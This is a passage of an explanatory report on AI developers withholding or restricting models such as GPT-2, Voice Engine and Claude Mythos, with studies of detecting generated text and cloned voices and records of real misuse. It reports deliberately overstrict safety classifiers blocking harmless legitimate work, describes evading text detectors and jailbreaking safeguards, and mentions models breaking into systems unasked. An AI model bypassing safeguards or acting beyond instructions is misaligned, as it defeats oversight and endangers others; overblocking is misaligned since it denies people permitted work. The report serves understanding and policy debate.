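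Withholding Voice Engine also protected OpenAI, whatever its competitors released, because a victim has no reason to sue OpenAI over a scam that used another company's product. OpenAI had already faced a dispute over voice imitation in May 2024, when the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that one of ChatGPT's preset voices sounded like her. The company said it had hired a different actor, but withdrew the voice. Avoiding liability is a sensible business aim, but it does not help victims if the abuse moves to another company's service.

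When substitutes are available, withholding a voice-cloning system prevents less misuse, but it also does less harm to legitimate users. Patients who had lost their voices could use ElevenLabs or open software instead of waiting for OpenAI. The people most harmed were probably those who would have benefited from OpenAI's lower price or its wide range of languages.

OpenAI's other stated aim was to warn people. In an interview for *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (Wright, 2024), Andrew Grotto of Stanford University, a former White House cybersecurity official, supported OpenAI's decision to wait for better safeguards. The same article wrongly stated that ElevenLabs could not copy a real person's voice. Anyone who believed this would have concluded that OpenAI was keeping the danger under control, when voice cloning was already on sale. Announcing that a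 model is too risky to release can therefore give false reassurance unless the developer makes clear that others offer the same capability.

Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, doubted that the limited tests were necessary. In her video commentary *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, she argued that fraudulent calls had already shown the risks, and called for independent assessment and rules covering every company. In her view, voluntary restraint leaves the outcome to whichever company cares least. The open models support this view, although rules on companies would not remove copies of weights that people already have.

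Some people saw the preview as publicity. A newsletter passage reposted by beSpacific called it "another tease" of a product that readers could not use. In *The AI Mythos*, Naureckas (2026) more broadly accuses AI companies of repeatedly exaggerating the destructive power of their products, quoting a critic of Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos. OpenAI's timing lends this some support, since the company had prepared prices and applied for a trademark shortly before saying it would hold the model back.

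GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* instead treated the preview as a warning. OpenAI had been showing the technology to senior policymakers in private since the summer of 2023, which could bring it little public attention. Schaake recalled a small meeting about a year before the announcement at which she read out a paragraph and then heard her own voice say things she had never said. OpenAI also did not follow the preview with a public launch, as companies normally do after a teaser. Publicity alone does not easily explain why OpenAI refused for so long to offer cloning to everyone while competitors made money from it, though it may have welcomed the attention.

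## Experiments on whether people can spot generated text and cloned voices

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta withheld models partly because they expected people to mistake the output for human writing or speech. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some show people generated material without warning and ask whether they believe it, much as someone would encounter a fake news story or a scam call. Others tell people that some of the material is fake and ask them to pick it out. The two kinds of result are not interchangeable, because someone who would spot a fake after a warning may still believe it without one.

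### Whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, began surveying readers in the summer of 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions of GPT-2. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) describes three experiments. Kreps paid for them from her own research funds, but Brundage worked for OpenAI, which also gave the team early access to the models.

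Researchers had three sizes of GPT-2 continue a New York Times article from its first sentence or two. The article was about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. The researchers kept only the best three or four of every 20 outputs, since a propagandist would do the same. About 1,500 people recruited online then each read either the real article or a generated version and said how credible it was. Solaiman and colleagues report that about 66% of readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible. The two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article, and one story from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article.

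Picking the stories by hand hid how bad GPT-2's output could be. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* quotes a rejected story that turned into a recipe for green Easter cake. In October 2019 the researchers therefore ran another experiment without hand-picking. A short program removed advertisements and unfinished sentences, and for each model about 200 people each read a different story. They rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

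The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full GPT-2. A score of 6.91 means the average answer was just under 3 out of 4, or roughly "somewhat believable". Each model was about twice the size of the one before, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. The second increase was not statistically significant, although the researchers expected it would be with more readers. This experiment included no real article, so the scores can't be used to judge how close any of the models came to journalism.

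Readers also explained their ratings. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others trusted a story because it quoted officials or matched their opinion of President Trump. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story. Nobody had asked them about that, so their silence is only limited evidence that they didn't suspect it.

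The remaining experiment measured both whether readers believed a story and whether it changed their views. Its 1,506 participants read about migrants travelling to the US border. The researchers started from articles by the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News, and showed each person a real article, a version generated by the full GPT-2, or the generated version with a warning that it might be false. Readers' party loyalties affected what they found credible, but the stories did little to change their views on immigration. Republicans favoured a border wall and Democrats opposed it, whatever they had read.

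This result doesn't show that generated propaganda is harmless. According to a Brookings article on the research, Russia's Internet Research Agency was trying to entrench Americans' attitudes in 2016, not to change them. Reading one article in a survey is also very different from seeing hundreds during an election campaign. The generated stories were not very good. The Associated Press version, which two people ranked the best of 20, ended by mentioning the president of Ukraine for no apparent reason.

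### GPT-2 in a public consultation

Max Weiss tested GPT-2 on a real government website. In October 2019 the US government was collecting comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss submitted 1,001 generated comments over four days, 55% of the 1,810 the government received.

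Weiss used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February. He trained it further on comments from 21 earlier consultations about similar plans, using free code and an old laptop. He estimated that the whole operation would cost less than $100. The model produced about 179,000 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept roughly half. Some contained invented personal experience, such as a social worker's 35 years in Idaho. After he submitted 897 comments, the website began blocking his computer, so he sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt.

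He then asked people to tell the generated comments from the others. Of 198 people who took the survey, 108 passed a preliminary test on obvious examples. They each judged 20 comments and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as chance. They recognised only 31% of the generated comments and mistook a third of the others for machine output, often because of typing errors. Some real commenters had left in the words "Insert Comment Here", apparently from a campaign group's template.

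The test undermines one assumption of OpenAI's staged release, that the smallest model was too weak to deceive people. Withholding the larger models offered no protection against public comments generated with the smallest one. That model was probably too weak to write a convincing news story, but a public comment is only a few sentences long, and Weiss had given the model thousands of examples to imitate and discarded its worst attempts.

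Weiss told the government what he had done on 4 November and withdrew the comments. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 the next day.

Weiss's experiment shows that one person could flood a consultation with convincing text, but people had already flooded consultations using simpler software. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. Software that swapped synonyms into standard sentences had produced most of them. Researchers could identify these comments afterwards from their repeated phrases, which would be much harder with text from GPT-2. Weiss proposed remedies that do not depend on recognising generated text, such as puzzles that are hard for software to solve and codes sent to a commenter's email address or phone.

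### Why a 95% accurate detector is not good enough

Software might recognise generated text when readers cannot. Solaiman and colleagues tested detectors on equal numbers of human-written and generated passages, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate when the generated passages came from the full GPT-2 model.

The accuracy of a simple detector that looked at words and word pairs depended on how the model picked its words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. Users can let it pick from every word or only from the 40 likeliest. The detector was 93% accurate on text from the full GPT-2 with the 40-word limit, but only 74% accurate without it. People, by contrast, found text written under such a limit the hardest to recognise in an experiment that Solaiman and colleagues cite, probably because it contains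 fewer strange words.

Detectors have weaknesses that people can exploit to avoid being caught. OpenAI trained one version of its detector only on text in which GPT-2 chose each word from the 40 most likely options, and it did no better than chance on text generated without that limit. Training on more varied text largely solved this problem. But when OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its detection methods fell to 76%. Short messages were also hard to classify, since OpenAI's best detector needed about 70 words to reach 90% accuracy.

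Even a detector that was reliably 95% accurate would wrongly flag many posts on a large website, where people write most of them. Suppose a site publishes a million posts in a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, are generated. If the detector is right about 95% of both kinds, it would catch 9,500 generated posts but also flag 5% of the 990,000 human posts, or 49,500. About five out of six of its 59,000 flags would be false.

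| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Generated posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Even 99.9% would be too low if only 0.1% of posts were generated, because half the posts flagged as generated would be human-written.

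A detector that misses most generated text can still be useful if it almost never flags human writing. The Middlebury researchers who had trained GPT-2 on extremist writing tested its output with the detector built for Grover, a rival text generator. The detector recognised only a small share of the generated texts but correctly classified nearly all the human ones. If such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, investigators have good reason to check who is posting, when and from where. Solaiman and colleagues expected this kind of information to remain essential, since a detector could not identify generated text that perfectly imitated human writing.

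### Whether readers can learn to recognise generated text

Practice and tools help people spot generated text to some extent. Solaiman and colleagues describe GLTR, a program that highlights words a language model would have rated unlikely. It raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. In the experiment on word limits, university students who had gone through several examples together did much better than online workers, whose accuracy was close to chance.

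Experience with newer models may help much more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or generated. The majority verdict of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article. People with little such experience did about as well as chance. Generated text could therefore still be detected in early 2025, even though models had become much better, but detecting it took skills that most readers lacked. The five experts also knew they were looking for generated text and had whole articles to judge, unlike someone skimming comments on a website.

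### Cloned voices

Two studies published in 2025 tested voice clones made with ElevenLabs' software, which had been on sale for more than a year when OpenAI announced Voice Engine. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers and played recordings to 604 listeners.

About half the listeners heard pairs of clips, with different words in each clip, and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. The median listener said "same" for every pair of real recordings of one person, and for 83% of pairs that matched a real recording with a clone of the same voice. For pairs of different people with similar voices, the median was only 11%, so listeners were not simply inclined to say "same".

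The other listeners heard single clips and knew that some were generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, which is better than chance but would be little help to someone deciding whether to send money. Longer clips and spontaneous speech were easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for clips read from a script and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions.

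Listeners did even worse when researchers removed some of the clues by deleting breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 real voices with clones of the same people, each made from about four minutes of speech, and with 40 AI voices that copied nobody in particular. Three groups of 50 British listeners heard different combinations of voices and said whether each was human.

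| What the group heard | Real voices called human | Clones called human | Other AI voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real voices and other AI voices | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real voices and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners called the clones human almost as often as they did the real voices. In the group that heard only real voices and clones, about 52% of judgements were correct, against about 64% in the study by Barrington and colleagues. Cleaning the recordings may account for much of the difference. In the earlier study, every listener correctly identified the same six recordings of real people, which contained mouth clicks, hesitations and background noise. A scammer could clean a recorded message in the same way but would find this harder in a live conversation.

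All three groups heard the same real recordings, but listeners who heard them alongside good clones were much less likely to believe the real voices were human. Convincing fakes can therefore also do harm without fooling anyone, by making people doubt genuine recordings.

Training may help less with voices than with text. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in March 2026, researchers briefly trained listeners on real and AI-generated speech. Afterwards, the listeners' brains responded to subtle differences between the two, but the listeners were no better at telling them apart. Longer training might work better.

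None of these experiments fully reproduces a fraudulent call. The listeners did not know the speakers, whereas a parent knows their child's voice well and might notice a flaw. But the listeners were also calm and attentive, and a parent who hears that their child has been arrested may not be. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool in ordinary life.

The results support OpenAI's belief that cloned voices can deceive people, but they are much weaker support for withholding Voice Engine, because the researchers made their convincing clones with a product anyone could buy.

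### Whether the evidence changed OpenAI's schedule

Kreps and her colleagues ran the text experiments while OpenAI was deciding what to release, so the results could have influenced it directly. They came too late for the 355-million-parameter model, which OpenAI published in May 2019, but OpenAI had some early results by August. In one group, 72% of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In the same announcement, it released the 774-million-parameter model and said it planned to publish the full one within a few months.

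The October experiment ended 19 days before that final release. OpenAI wrote in November that the scores made it "more inclined to release" the full model. It had treated an earlier set of results as a reason for caution, but had published a larger model that time too.

The two responses are compatible. In August OpenAI was considering how convincing generated text was, and in November how much another model would add. But a developer that compares each model only with the last one it released can justify many small increases without considering the total increase. The full GPT-2 scored 0.19 points above the model OpenAI had published in August, but 0.84 above the one it had published in May.

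Average scores also understate how useful the full model was to someone willing to pick out its best stories. Nineteen readers gave its output perfect marks for believability, accuracy and clarity, compared with 14 for the next size down. That difference is too small to prove much, but a propagandist who needs only a few stories would care most about the best ones.

Even a much larger survey could not have settled whether to withhold GPT-2. It would have shown how easily the model could deceive readers, but not how many people would use it for that, how much they would publish, or whether withholding it would stop them.

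There is little sign that the experiments changed the schedule. OpenAI published the full model 11 weeks after the August announcement, as planned. It had said that a partner's findings might change the plan, but had not specified what credibility score would do so. The results gave OpenAI a reason to continue, and it is unclear whether any plausible result would have made it stop.

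## Misuse recorded once comparable systems were available

Experiments show that generated text and cloned voices can fool people, but only records of real misuse show whether anyone has used them to do so. For each kind of output, the table gives the time from a comparable system's public release to early recorded misuse.

| Output | Comparable system open to the public | Early recorded misuse | Gap |
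|---|---|---|---|
| Text | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 49 machine-written news sites, April 2023 | 3 years 8 months |
| Images | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Sexual images of children, spring 2023 | 7 to 9 months |
| Voices | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Fake call from President Biden, January 2024 | 12 months |

The true gaps may be shorter, because people record misuse only when they look for it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, began monitoring AI only in 2023. Its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) dates the foundation's first sighting of AI-generated abuse images to spring of that year. The FBI did not publish a separate count of AI-related fraud until its report for 2025.

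### Text: content farms, propaganda and scams

In 2019, OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 and found people discussing it but no cases of it. The closest thing to an attack was an experiment in which Weiss submitted many machine-written comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan. Large counts of machine-written text in circulation date from after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

In April 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 49 sites written mostly or entirely by AI. Some published hundreds of articles a day to attract advertising, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. By March 2026 NewsGuard and the detection company Pangram Labs had identified more than 3,000 such sites (NewsGuard, 2026). The Decoder reported that the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month.

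Some of that sixtyfold growth probably reflects better detection. In 2023 NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often leave behind, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains, a method that finds only careless publishers. The newer count uses Pangram's software. Some of the sites spread propaganda or false stories, as OpenAI had feared, but many exist to earn advertising money, which was not among the four malicious uses OpenAI listed in 2019.

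Influence campaigns are closer to what developers originally feared. Since early 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the campaigns it catches, and it rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A category 1 campaign stays on one platform and reaches nobody beyond its own accounts, while a category 4 campaign has got its message into mainstream media. The scale measures how far a message spread, which is easier to observe than whether it changed anyone's mind.

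| OpenAI's report | Campaigns rated | Rating out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | None above 2 |
| February 2026 | Two Russia-linked and one about a Russian "cult leader" held in Argentina | 3 to 4 |
| June 2026 | Two from China | 1 |
| August 2026 | One from Russia | 3 |
| October 2026 | One from Russia and one from Iran | 5 and 4 |

The highest rating went to a Russian group that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the think tank's claims drew fact-checks and official denials. But local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced most of its original content. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*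 (2026). Much of the campaign's success therefore came from people it had hired, and the rating is weak evidence of how much AI added.

The Iranian campaign looks more like the misuse OpenAI had described in 2019. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Many of the stories drew few comments or reactions.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an accidental experiment that helps explain why easily generated text often achieves little. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six different accounts each posted one. The most popular tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views, while the least popular came from an account with 827 followers and got 57. Six tweets are a small sample, but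 they suggest that propagandists find it harder to reach an audience than to produce text.

Influence operators can also get text easily by copying it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute whose website claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet.

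OpenAI's reports don't reliably show the total amount of misuse, since the company sees only what people do with its own models. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The same user described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. OpenAI learned of this effort only because someone involved also used ChatGPT.

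The refusal kept OpenAI's model out of the campaign, but the campaign went ahead. It seems to have failed, since none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it has a stake in some of them. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese attempts to turn Americans against the data centres that OpenAI's business needs. The finding that these attempts got almost no response is more credible because OpenAI would have gained more from reporting a serious threat.

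Fraudsters have also used generated text. In its February report, OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them and passed them to human scammers, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The scammers' own records suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

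### Images: sexual abuse material

Abuse of image generators became visible much sooner. Within nine months of Stable Diffusion's release, the Internet Watch Foundation was finding AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse.

The growth rate of AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends on the measure. The number of images and videos rose by 14% in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to the foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the annual totals include all the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000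 to 4,600.

The jump in videos is good evidence that weak technology can limit misuse. People were already making still images of this kind in 2023, so lack of demand cannot explain why there were almost no videos in 2024. Realistic videos first appeared that year and became common once the tools improved. A 2024 count would have made video generators seem to pose little danger of this kind, and it would have been out of date within a year.

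AI-generated material is still a small part of reported child abuse imagery. The foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so reports with AI material made up about 0.16%. Total reports rose by 20,300 that year, and those with AI material rose by 298. This small share can still do serious harm. Analysts put 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe category under British law, and some offenders train models on photographs of real victims.

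The image count can overstate the number of children depicted because offenders sometimes generate large sets of pictures of one child, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out. Analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the victim from older material, so they probably mistake some generated images for photographs and leave them out of the AI figures.

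The foundation's figures also don't show what share of the material came from open-weight models, but there is indirect evidence that open models matter. The foundation describes a retraining method, low-rank adaptation, that can produce realistic fakes of a particular child from as few as 20 pictures in 15 minutes. Retraining a model at home requires its weights, and the developer of a hosted model could refuse such a request. But the foundation also reports that single applications now handle the whole process with minimal effort. Some of these may run open models behind a simple website, and nobody can tell from the finished picture alone.

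Report Remove, a British service that helps young people get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures count only cases in which the child believed the picture was fake and knew where to report it, so many others must go uncounted. They also leave out adults, because the service is for children.

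### Voices: a robocall and the fraud figures

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a Democratic political consultant, admitted being behind it. He was accused of hiring a magician to make the recording, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Voice cloning had been on public sale for a year, and OpenAI announced Voice Engine about ten weeks after the call, so withholding that model could not have prevented it.

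The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned AI-generated voices in robocalls the next month, and in September it ordered Kramer to pay $6 million. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that transmitted the calls, had already agreed to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024). The case against Kramer did not depend on the new ruling. When the FCC (2024) proposed the fine, it cited older rules against faking a caller's number, which were not written with voice cloning in mind but were enough to punish him once investigators had identified him. Kramer had chosen the number of a well-known local political operative who had nothing to do with the scheme, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

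Propagandists have since used fake recordings abroad. The Russian group with the Latin American think tank released one in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released another, of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. Johnson reports that the Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

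Fraud is harder to measure. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to online crime in 2025, and the FBI linked $893 million of this to AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

| Type of crime in 2025 | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email fraud | $3 billion | More than $30 million | 1% |
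| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All online crime | Nearly $21 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Most of these figures do not separate cloned voices from fake profiles, videos and documents. The best exception is the figure for "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, such as a grandchild, and asks for money. SecureWorld's *FBI* puts losses from these scams at just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI total. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, lists another $797.9 million lost to people impersonating government officials, but does not record how much involved a cloned voice. Distress calls dominate public warnings about voice cloning but account for very little of the recorded losses, although $5 million can still be enough to ruin many households.

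The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Victims who don't suspect a cloned voice are unlikely to mention one, and better clones raise less suspicion. Other victims may blame AI when the caller was a human mimic. Many people never report fraud at all, and the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low.

iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* goes further and infers from the small AI share of investment losses that most victims cannot recognise the technology. That does not follow. The share would be just as small if most investment scammers had no need of AI, and they were stealing billions before it was any good. The figures also cannot show how much of the $893 million the same criminals would have stolen by other means.

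### Whether the fears about GPT-2 were wrong or early

There are two main explanations for why little misuse was reported after GPT-2's release. OpenAI may have been wrong about what people would do with convincing text, in which case misuse should have stayed rare as models improved. Or GPT-2 may have been too weak and taken too much work to use, in which case misuse should have spread once better models arrived. The content farms, scams and propaganda reported since 2023 mostly support the second explanation.

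An old laptop gave Weiss enough computing power. The hard part was sorting good text from bad, which Weiss and the Cornell researchers both did by hand. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that convincing output still needed human oversight. Someone who has to read several fake stories to find a usable one might be able to write one as easily. The Rybar user, by contrast, got seven tweets from one prompt, and at least six were good enough to post.

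Newer models also do things that GPT-2 could barely do. GPT-2 could continue a passage, but it translated badly and could not reliably follow instructions. In one of the Cambodian scams, the criminals used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their victims, and also asked it for replies in the style of a lawyer. A propagandist probably based in Russia told ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and gave it a manager's corrections to some of the articles. OpenAI's warning concentrated on writing text from scratch, so it left out some of the most useful criminal applications.

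Howard reported that some critics saw nothing special in GPT-2. They were right that the model posed little danger, but OpenAI correctly anticipated that later models would be misused. It still seems to have overestimated how much easily produced text would help a propagandist. Seven years later, many of the campaigns OpenAI catches reach almost nobody despite having far better models, and the more successful ones depend on established news outlets or accounts that already have followers.

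The early timing also weakens the case for having withheld GPT-2. The delay ended about three and a half years before NewsGuard's first count, so it could not have postponed the later misuse. It could have helped only by giving people time to prepare, and little of that preparation lasted. OpenAI trained its detector on GPT-2's writing, but by the time machine-written news sites became common, their owners were using other models.

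## Models delayed or restricted for their hacking ability, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the weights once they were published. It retrained a copy to be better at biology and hacking, judged that even this copy fell below its "High" risk level, and published the models on 5 August.

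New models became much better at hacking within months. In capture-the-flag exercises, a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on these exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI started planning as though every new model might reach the High level for hacking, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

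Developers feared both misuse, in which a criminal or spy uses such a model to attack someone, and unauthorised action, in which the model breaks into a system during a task without being asked to. Unauthorised action had played no part in the decisions about GPT-2 or Voice Engine. Withholding a model does little to prevent unauthorised action, because the developer's staff still have to train and test the model. Vetting customers does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions either. A model that follows instructions perfectly may be even more useful to a criminal.

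| Start | Model | What the developer held back | Main fear | End or current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | gpt-oss | Weights | Misuse | Released 5 August 2025 |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | All public access | Misuse | Public got Fable 5, with safeguards, on 9 June |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Use without cyber safeguards | Misuse | Vetted users only |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Parts of development, then release | Both | Phased release from 3 September |
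| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | October launch | Unauthorised action | A later version was out by mid-November |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | General access | Misuse | Approved customers only |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | New Claude models | General release | Misuse | Paused until classifiers improve |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Next Claude model | Start of training | Both | January 2027 at the earliest |

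### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

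Anthropic later explained that models of this class were good at exploiting flaws as well as finding them, and at carrying out several stages of an attack, from scouting a target to moving through its network. It concluded that they could make attacks substantially easier and cheaper. A criminal with such a model would need less skill, and a skilled one could attack more targets.

Anthropic also said in April that it hoped to offer this level of capability to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. This was a clearer condition for ending the restriction than OpenAI gave in February 2019, when it promised only to discuss GPT-2 again in six months. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether its safeguards were reliable enough.

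The public waited nine weeks while Anthropic worked on its classifiers and the Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. The delay applied to defenders outside the programme as well as to any attackers.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic announced that its safeguards were robust enough for a general release. It offered one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. The partners' version had its cyber safeguards lifted and cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

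Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to distil the model. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers flagged requests, and Anthropic tells users each time this happens. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

Anthropic could withhold the hacking ability and still let people use the model for programming, finance or scientific diagrams. It reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. OpenAI did not have this option with GPT-2. It could publish a smaller model, but that model was worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

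The weakness of this arrangement is that only the safeguards separate the public from the restricted version. Outsiders needed an Anthropic-approved account to use Mythos Preview, but anyone could reach the model underlying Fable 5 and try to get around the classifiers. Anthropic expected people to try, since criminals could make money by getting past them.

Anthropic was particularly worried about universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. It offered outsiders rewards for finding one, but over 1,000 hours of testing produced none. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and the model complied with none. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

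These results are encouraging, but the public can put in far more effort than any group of testers. If 100 million people used a model and one in 100,000 spent an hour looking for a weakness, together they would match the 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make finding one slow and expensive enough that it could detect and stop attackers before they used it on a large scale.

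To support that monitoring, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on this data and to log each time an employee viewed it. The company later acknowledged that the change had hurt its relations with customers.

The safeguards also hindered people doing legitimate work. Anthropic said it had deliberately made the classifiers too strict so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but someone who repairs insecure software for a living might trigger them many times a day. Most requests about biology and chemistry also went to the weaker model, although Anthropic considered the new one very promising for medical research.

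The risk of the model acting without authorisation had little to do with the decision to restrict Mythos 5. In Anthropic's automated tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale.

### The US government's restriction

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received the export-control order that led it to switch off both models for everyone. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not specify the national security concern. Anthropic later said that officials had learned of the Amazon researchers' method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

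The company complied but disagreed, because other public models could find the same few minor flaws. It argued that every developer's safeguards have similarly narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* set out the government's argument. Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people could easily bypass them, the public version might be dangerous too. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how much the bypass revealed. The narrow example Anthropic described is weak evidence that someone could unlock the model's full hacking ability.

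Nationality was a poor guide to who might misuse the model. The order would have excluded a foreign hospital's security team but left an American criminal with access.

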